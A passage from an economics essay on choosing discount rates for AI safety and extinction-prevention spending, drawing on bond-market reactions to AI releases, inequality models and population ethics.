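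These totals are hard to believe. For the yearly probability of utopia or extinction to fall by 2.93 percentage points, it must have been at least that high in 2022. If it stayed at that level, the chance of one or the other within thirty years would be nearly 60 percent. The fall would also have happened during the three years in which AI improved fastest. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and discuss several alternatives.

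Most of the gains from AI might go to wealthy households, which save a large share of any extra income and so increase the demand for bonds. AI might also make the US government a safer borrower. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. If markets fully reflected that, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. This could happen without any change in the discount factor M, because investors would be less worried about the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US default, which showed no clear pattern around the releases.

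PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall to the term premium, the extra return investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. A planner could infer little about expected growth from that part of the fall.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 models, of which 23 are open-weight, which anyone can download and run, and 24 are closed. By 15 trading days after a closed release, yields on 30-year Treasury bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to their trend. After an open release, they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. The difference between open and closed releases is statistically strong (p below 0.01), but the rise after open releases is less certain. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

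Forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release, and neither the quality of the models nor their distance from the frontier explained the difference. This makes it harder to interpret yields as a measure of how transformative investors expect AI to be. Investors may care about who will profit from AI or how much companies will need to borrow. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results were similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open-weight, so the conclusion depends partly on which releases a researcher counts.

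Neither paper shows that the level of interest rates is low because of AI. Both measure changes over a few weeks, and larger changes can happen between releases.

### Current yields and official rates

Real interest rates have risen sharply. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95 percent above inflation in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*), up from 1.84 percent at an auction a year earlier (Enna 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). The long-term average is 0.99 percent (YCharts 2026, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*), so Weitzman's 1 percent is a fair summary of the past but only about a third of the current rate.

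Yields for longer horizons are similar. The 30-year TIPS yield was about 2.95 percent on 24 September 2026 (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). In mid-July it had reached 3.05 percent, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced the 30-year security in 2010, according to *3% Real TIPS Yields* (Advisor Perspectives 2026).

The past year's rise of 1.1 percentage points in the ten-year yield may have causes other than AI. Government borrowing and monetary policy also move real yields, and the release dates that Andrews and Farboodi studied end before most of the rise. If a greater chance of utopia or extinction had caused the whole rise, that chance would have increased by roughly 10 percentage points over a ten-year horizon. TIPS yields also measure the risk-free rate imperfectly, since they include a term premium and compensation for being harder to sell than ordinary Treasury bonds.

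The restored US guidance for regulations, Circular A-4, takes its 7 percent default from the pre-tax return on private investment. It also gives a rate of 3 percent, an estimate of the rate at which consumers trade present for future consumption. The White House budget office's November 2023 version had a base rate of 2 percent, which the office derived from about thirty years of government bond yields. The office also adopted that rate in Circular A-94, which covers federal spending programs and had relied mainly on 7 percent since 1992.

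| Source of the rate | Rate | Value today of the $1.5 billion benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman's historical average | 1% | $1.36 billion |
| US circulars of 2023 | 2% | $1.23 billion |
| Ten-year TIPS, December 2026 | 2.95% | $1.12 billion |
| Restored Circular A-4, lower rate | 3% | $1.11 billion |
| Extended Ramsey formula, 2% growth | 4.8% | $0.93 billion |
| Restored Circular A-4, default rate | 7% | $0.74 billion |

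The market's current rate is almost the same as the lower official rate, and the billion-dollar program passes at both. Its margin is $120 million, compared with $360 million at Weitzman's rate.

### When a planner disagrees with the market

A planner may suspect that bond investors are wrong about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH*, that low long-term rates meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are also consistent with a modest chance of transformative AI that markets have priced correctly, since a 10 percent chance of a boom or extinction within 30 years adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the rate.

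Interest rates could fail to reflect the prospect of transformative AI for a long time. Investors who expect extinction can bet on higher rates, but they benefit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Investors who expect a boom would be paid when they were already rich, so the extra money would be worth less to them. Neither group has a strong reason to make the large bets that would correct interest rates.

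By the earlier calculation, a planner who believes there is an even chance of 10 percent growth has a ten-year rate of 10.5 percent, while the government can borrow at 2.95 percent. At the planner's rate, the program's $1.5 billion benefit is worth $527 million today, so the program is not worth $1 billion of current taxes.

If the government borrows the $1 billion, taxpayers will owe $1.34 billion in ten years and receive an expected benefit of $1.5 billion on the same date. If the benefit is uncorrelated with marginal utility, the planner's view of growth reduces the present value of both sums by the same proportion, so the program is worth funding. Discounting at the market rate leads to the same conclusion, even though the planner thinks the market is mistaken.

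This works only if the government can borrow as much as it wants. At the planner's rate, borrowing $1 billion and giving it to people today would produce a net benefit of $528 million, compared with only $55 million for the safety program. The handout does better because people today are poor compared with people in the expected boom. If lenders or voters limit the total debt, the two uses compete for funds, and the planner should apply a rate closer to 10.5 percent.

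By contrast, a planner who is more worried than the market about a recoverable disaster could set the discount rate too low. Suppose the planner's own rate is zero. A program that costs $1 billion and returns $1.2 billion in ten years would pass at that rate, but inflation-linked bonds would return $1.34 billion for the same money. The planner should buy the bonds instead, as long as they would still pay after the disaster and the program's benefit is uncorrelated with marginal utility.

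The market rate is therefore a good measure of the return a small safety program has to exceed when the government can freely borrow and lend, but it is a poor basis for beliefs about AI. Planners who think the market underestimates AI should use their own probability of catastrophe to calculate the program's benefit. Whenever they have to trade present consumption against future consumption, they should also account for the growth that the same beliefs imply.

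The market rate is even less useful for valuing efforts to prevent extinction, because the relevant rate is ρ plus the hazards that the program leaves in place, while a bond yield also reflects growth and uncertainty. If the true yield is 2.95 percent and Weitzman's values for the other terms are right, ρ + h would have to be −1.35 percent. Either those values are wrong or the formula leaves something out, and in both cases a planner has to choose ρ on other grounds.

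## Whose consumption and whose survival count

National consumption figures don't show how consumption is divided, and asset prices reflect only the people who trade. A planner who relies on a representative agent can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even when an AI catastrophe kills nobody.

### The same total, divided differently

Suppose society consists of equal numbers of workers, who consume 1 each, and owners, who consume 2. An AI shock then moves income from wages to profits, so workers consume 0.5 and owners 2.5. Average consumption is 1.5 before and after. With a γ of 2, the marginal utility of a representative agent who consumes that average would stay at 0.44.

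The average of people's actual marginal utilities rises from 0.625 before the shock (the average of 1 for workers and 0.25 for owners) to 2.08 afterwards (the average of 4 and 0.16). The workers' loss raises the average far more than the owners' gain lowers it.

Now suppose the shock has a 10 percent chance of happening in ten years, ρ is 1 percent, and a program pays out only if it happens. Total consumption is the same in every state, so the payoff is uncorrelated with it. The right discount rate still depends on who pays for the program and who benefits:

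| Who pays and who benefits | Value today of $1 in expected payoff | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The representative agent | $0.90 | 1.0% |
| Everyone equally | $3.01 | −11.0% |
| Workers only | $3.62 | −12.9% |
| Owners only | $0.58 | 5.5% |

A planner who looked only at national consumption would value a program for everyone at less than a third of its true worth. This is another problem for the premise that the benefits of AI safety are uncorrelated with marginal utility, because even good evidence that those benefits are unrelated to GDP would not establish the premise.

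### When one agent can stand for everyone

One agent can represent everyone if people share risks in proportion to their consumption. If a disaster halved both groups' consumption, average marginal utility would quadruple, from 0.625 to 2.5, and so would the representative agent's. Inequality therefore causes an error in the calculation only if it changes when the payoff arrives.

People can also create this kind of sharing by trading if markets are complete, meaning that anyone can buy or sell a contract that pays out in any particular state. Before the shock, workers could agree to give owners 0.05 if it doesn't happen and receive 0.45 if it does, which is a fair price if the shock has a 10 percent probability. Workers would then consume 0.95 and owners 2.05 whether or not the shock happened, so nobody's marginal utility would depend on it. More generally, people with the same γ and the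 same beliefs would trade until everyone's consumption rose and fell by the same percentage, and the same M would then apply to all of them.

That M would still not account for fairness. After the trade, an extra dollar would do about 4.7 times as much good for a worker as for an owner, but their dollars have equal weight in market prices. A planner who cares about wellbeing would have to give workers' dollars more weight separately.

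Ordinary bonds are a poor substitute for this insurance. Without trade, workers would pay $118 today for a guaranteed $100 in ten years, because they might badly need it, while owners would pay only $87. Workers would therefore lend to owners until both groups valued a bond equally. But a bond pays the same amount whether or not the shock happens, so it cannot remove the difference between the two outcomes. The groups would still disagree about the value of a program that pays only after the shock, even though they agreed on the risk-free rate. The rule for uncorrelated payoffs still holds when markets are incomplete, as long as each person measures the correlation with their own marginal utility.

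### What AI share prices can reveal

*Hedging the Singularity* applies this reasoning to the stock market. AI agents wrote most of the paper under the direction of Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In its model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. Households want to insure against this by owning the companies that will displace them, but founders hold many of those shares privately and some of the companies don't exist yet. So households instead buy publicly traded AI shares, whose dividends would more than triple.

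Suppose the advance has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and carries no risk of extinction. AI shares then cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend, while other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If a fifth of such advances caused extinction, the ratios would fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because investors would get no value from dividends after extinction. Most of the gap between the two ratios would disappear if households could also buy the private shares.

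The model uses a γ of 4, so a household values a dollar after the advance at about 3.2 times a dollar before it. Someone who used national consumption would value it at only 0.2 times, a sixteenth as much. The choice even changes which way the risk-free rate moves. With the paper's other inputs, the Euler equation gives a rate of 12.0 percent if there is no chance of an advance. A yearly chance of 1 percent lowers the rate to 9.9 percent when calculated from household consumption, but raises it to 12.8 percent when calculated from national consumption. (All three are high because the paper combines a large γ with a ρ of about 4 percent.)

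High prices for AI shares are therefore ambiguous evidence about which discount rate a planner should use. Investors may expect to become rich, which would justify a high rate, or they may fear becoming poor, which would justify a low rate for any program whose benefits arrive when AI displaces them.

Taxes also matter. In the paper's most extreme case, total consumption grows tenfold while the household's consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on the owners would raise the household to 3.5 times its starting consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. With a γ of 4 and no tax, an extra dollar would be worth 16 times as much to the household as it is today. The tax would reduce that to less than a hundredth of today's value. So a planner can't choose a discount rate for the aftermath of an AI boom without guessing how governments will share the gains.

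These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Chen also warns in the preface that the paper's result on when households would rather block AI development altogether is incorrect as written, because it should have excluded extinction risk.

### Safe rates in an unequal boom

In Maresca's 2026 model, workers' demand for safety keeps the risk-free rate near zero despite growth of 11 percent. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the explanation that workers who depend on their wages and have no access to risky investments save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, according to the abstract that Marginal Revolution reproduces, and bond yields fall slightly at every maturity.

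A planner in that economy would have to choose between rates much further apart than Weitzman's two. The $1.5 billion benefit from the opening example would be worth $1.5 billion at a rate of zero and about $200 million at 20 percent. The zero rate suits a benefit that reaches workers whatever happens to the economy, and the 20 percent rate suits one that rises and falls with profits. A program that protected workers from displacement should be discounted at a rate below zero. Someone who saw only the safe rate might wrongly conclude that investors expected no boom.

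In Maresca's 2025 model, households that are richer when AI arrives receive more of the automated labor, so households compete to own more capital beforehand. Because they all save more, none gains on the others, and all consume less in the meantime. Savers hold bonds only if the interest makes up for the claim on future AI labor that they would get by owning capital, so one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

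Extra saving also lowers the return that capital produces, so this return falls below the interest rate. A government that paid for AI safety by displacing private investment would give up only the lower return. If it paid by cutting people's consumption, the higher interest rate would be the better guide, since people are already giving up more consumption than they would like. In most textbook models the two rates are equal, so the planner can use the same rate wherever the money comes from.

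Maresca, as quoted in The Breakdown, sees the two papers as marking out "the range of theoretical possibilities". They differ in their assumptions about who can buy which assets and how AI's profits will be divided, and no one can yet observe either. Wachter and Wachter find a response in between. Their model has long-term growth averaging about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. The risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point and the premium on shares by about 3 points. Lewis (2026), in *Money Supplies*, summarizes research finding that uncertainty about AI-driven growth can itself lower Treasury yields, because bondholders stand to gain more from a boom in tax revenue than they would lose from a slump.

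### People who are not yet born

Everyone in these models can save, but people who will be born in 2060 hold no assets today, so no market price reflects what they would pay to exist or to be safe. Their interests affect today's interest rates only if people now alive save on their behalf.

A planner can count future people directly. Jones does this by adding a term W_F to V, the value of survival to people now alive, so the benefit of lowering extinction risk becomes proportional to V + W_F. W_F is the ratio of future people to the present population, multiplied by the value of a future life. Jones sets the ratio at one and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. Both choices are cautious, since the future population could be far larger and AI might make lives longer and richer.

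Adding this one generation raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. In Jones's simulations, average spending rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33 to 15 percent. Jones describes the change as a tripling of V, but the 29.5 percent figure corresponds to multiplying V by about 3.7, apparently because the model deducts ten years from the remaining lives of people now alive and nothing from future lives.

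When all ten years of cost were counted, the best spending at baseline was zero, so whether society should spend anything depends on whether future generations are counted. The next table extends the calculation to larger numbers of future people.

| Future people counted per person now alive | Best spending by Jones's method, percent of GDP a year | Best spending with all ten years of cost counted |
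|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 29.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 49 | 27 |
| 100 | 68 | 49 |

A planner who counted a hundred future people for each living one would spend half of GDP for ten years to lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.52 percent. People who expect humanity to last for many thousands of years would consider that ratio low.

Growiec and Prettner also ask what a benevolent planner would do on behalf of all humankind. If no amount of spending can eliminate the extinction risk, their planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. That result reverses only if wellbeing can grow without limit as people get richer, in which case a large enough economic boom can outweigh the chance of extinction.

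### The case from present lives alone

Longtermists believe we should give very heavy weight to how our actions affect the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should not base catastrophe policy on that belief, and don't need to. They object that the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it supports more spending on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, but also implies that people now alive should accept extreme sacrifices for very small reductions in risk, as in the last row of the table. They think a democratic government can't impose such sacrifices on its citizens.

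They base their own case on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a package of measures for the United States. The package would cost about $320 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They estimate that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

At $10 million a life, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed every American would be worth $3.4 trillion, more than ten times the package's cost. The benefits would still cover the cost if the catastrophe killed only about a tenth of Americans. The AI part alone would be worth $10 billion if it lowered the risk of losing all Americans by one in 340,000.

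The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment, like every other estimate of how well prevention works. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds like ours in 2023 and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody can check this claim, although it sounds modest. Their case is more robust than Jones's because the package costs only about 0.1 percent of GDP a year. It can fall well short of expectations and still be worthwhile, whereas a program costing 15.8 percent of GDP has no such margin.

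They would also let governments count whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of people not yet born. If every American gave $100 a year for this, the total over ten years would be $340 billion, slightly more than the whole package costs. The amount would depend on how much citizens care about the future, even if philosophers showed that they ought to care more.

A longtermist could reply that governments act on many moral principles without following them to the extreme. A state can take human rights seriously and still refuse to bankrupt itself for them, so it could also give future people some weight and limit what it sacrifices for them. That seems right, but the limit would then determine how much the government spends, and the longtermist argument doesn't specify that limit.

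### Counting possible people

On a total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, whenever they live. Extinction is then bad mostly because of the future lives it would prevent. Perhaps the best argument for this view starts from the nearly universal belief that creating a person who would suffer terribly from birth to death is wrong because of that suffering. If the bad things in a possible life count against creating it, it is hard to explain why the good things shouldn't count in favor.

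The alternative is to count only people who already exist. The best argument for this is that a benefit has to be a benefit to someone. Extinction would deprive living people of their remaining years, but a person who is never conceived cannot be worse off. This fits the common view that a couple who decide against having another child have not harmed anybody.

The next table compares the two views for an extinction ten years from now. It assumes that everyone alive today is 40 and has 40 years left, that the population stays constant, and that other dangers create a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. A year of life is worth $250,000, and the planner discounts each year separately.

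| Pure time preference, ρ | Value of survival per person alive today, counting only them | Counting everyone who would ever live | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7.3 million | $248 million | 34 |
| 0.5% | $6.5 million | $39 million | 6.1 |
| 1% | $5.7 million | $20 million | 3.6 |
| 3% | $3.6 million | $5.9 million | 1.7 |

The choice of ρ matters much more if possible people count. Lowering ρ from 3 percent to zero doubles the value of survival if only existing people count, but multiplies it by more than 40 on a total view. Conversely, whether possible people count makes little difference to a planner who sets ρ at 3 percent.

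If ρ is zero, the value that the total view places on survival depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise last. If only natural dangers remained, with a risk of extinction of less than one in 870,000 a year, survival would be worth more than $200 billion per person alive today. Almost any spending would then pass a cost-benefit test, however unlikely it was to work. Many people therefore doubt the total view, or at least doubt that planners should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values.

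Counting only existing people is also awkward because the value of preventing extinction then shrinks as today's population ages. Without pure time preference, a 40-year-old would lose 30 years of life in an extinction ten years from now, worth $7.5 million, but only ten years of life in one thirty years from now, worth $2.5 million. This decline is equivalent to a discount rate of 5.5 percent a year. The decline is slower in a real population, which includes children, but the value would still reach zero within about a century. On this view, extinction in 2150 would hardly matter, even though billions of people might die in it.

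A more moderate version avoids this by counting everyone who would be alive when the extinction happened, including those born between now and then. They would be victims even if people who are never conceived don't count. The earlier calculation that saving a life in thirty years is worth $7.4 million today relies on this version, because it assumes people alive then will have as much life ahead of them as people do now.

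The choice of view also affects whether to delay a dangerous technology. Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and ρ is zero. The lower risk is worth about $73,000 to each existing person, so existing people should accept the delay only if they would lose less than $7,300 a year by waiting. They might lose much more than that if AI could cure fatal diseases. On the total view, the lower risk is worth about $2.5 million per person, so the delay is much easier to justify.

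### The dispute over pure time preference

The best argument for setting ρ to zero is that when people are born, like where they are born, does not affect how much their suffering matters. Growth and the extinction hazard have their own terms in the discount rate, so ρ represents only a preference for earlier wellbeing.

The strongest objection to a ρ of zero is the sacrifice it would require. With an extinction hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the present generation should give up a year's wellbeing if that would raise wellbeing in every later year by slightly more than a thousandth of that amount. Each later generation would face the same choice. For ordinary investments, growth reduces the required sacrifice because later generations will be richer and need the money less. Growth cancels out when a planner values survival, so nothing comparable limits how much people should spend on preventing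 extinction under a low ρ.

Another defense of a positive ρ appeals to partiality. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and a government that acts for its citizens might reasonably do the same. But partiality should depend on how closely people are related to us, and after a few generations everyone is equally remote. With a constant ρ of 1 percent a year, someone alive in 500 years counts 148 times as much as someone alive in 1,000 years, although we have no closer tie to the first.

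Some economists prefer to infer ρ from people's behavior rather than from philosophy because they think a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. This makes sense for projects whose costs and benefits fall on the same people. But saving decisions mostly show how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, which doesn't by itself justify discounting other people's lives at the same rate. Behavior also doesn't give a clear number, since recent bond yields imply a negative ρ under Weitzman's other assumptions.

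Averaging over the disagreement tends to favor a low rate. Suppose a planner gives even odds to a ρ of zero and a ρ of 3 percent, and averages the resulting values of survival. On the total view, the planner would act as if ρ were about 0.1 percent, because the value at the lower rate is 42 times as large and makes up most of the average. If only existing people count, the same procedure gives a ρ of about 1.2 percent. The procedure is contentious because the ethical theory that assigns the largest values determines the result, even when the planner thinks that theory is probably wrong.
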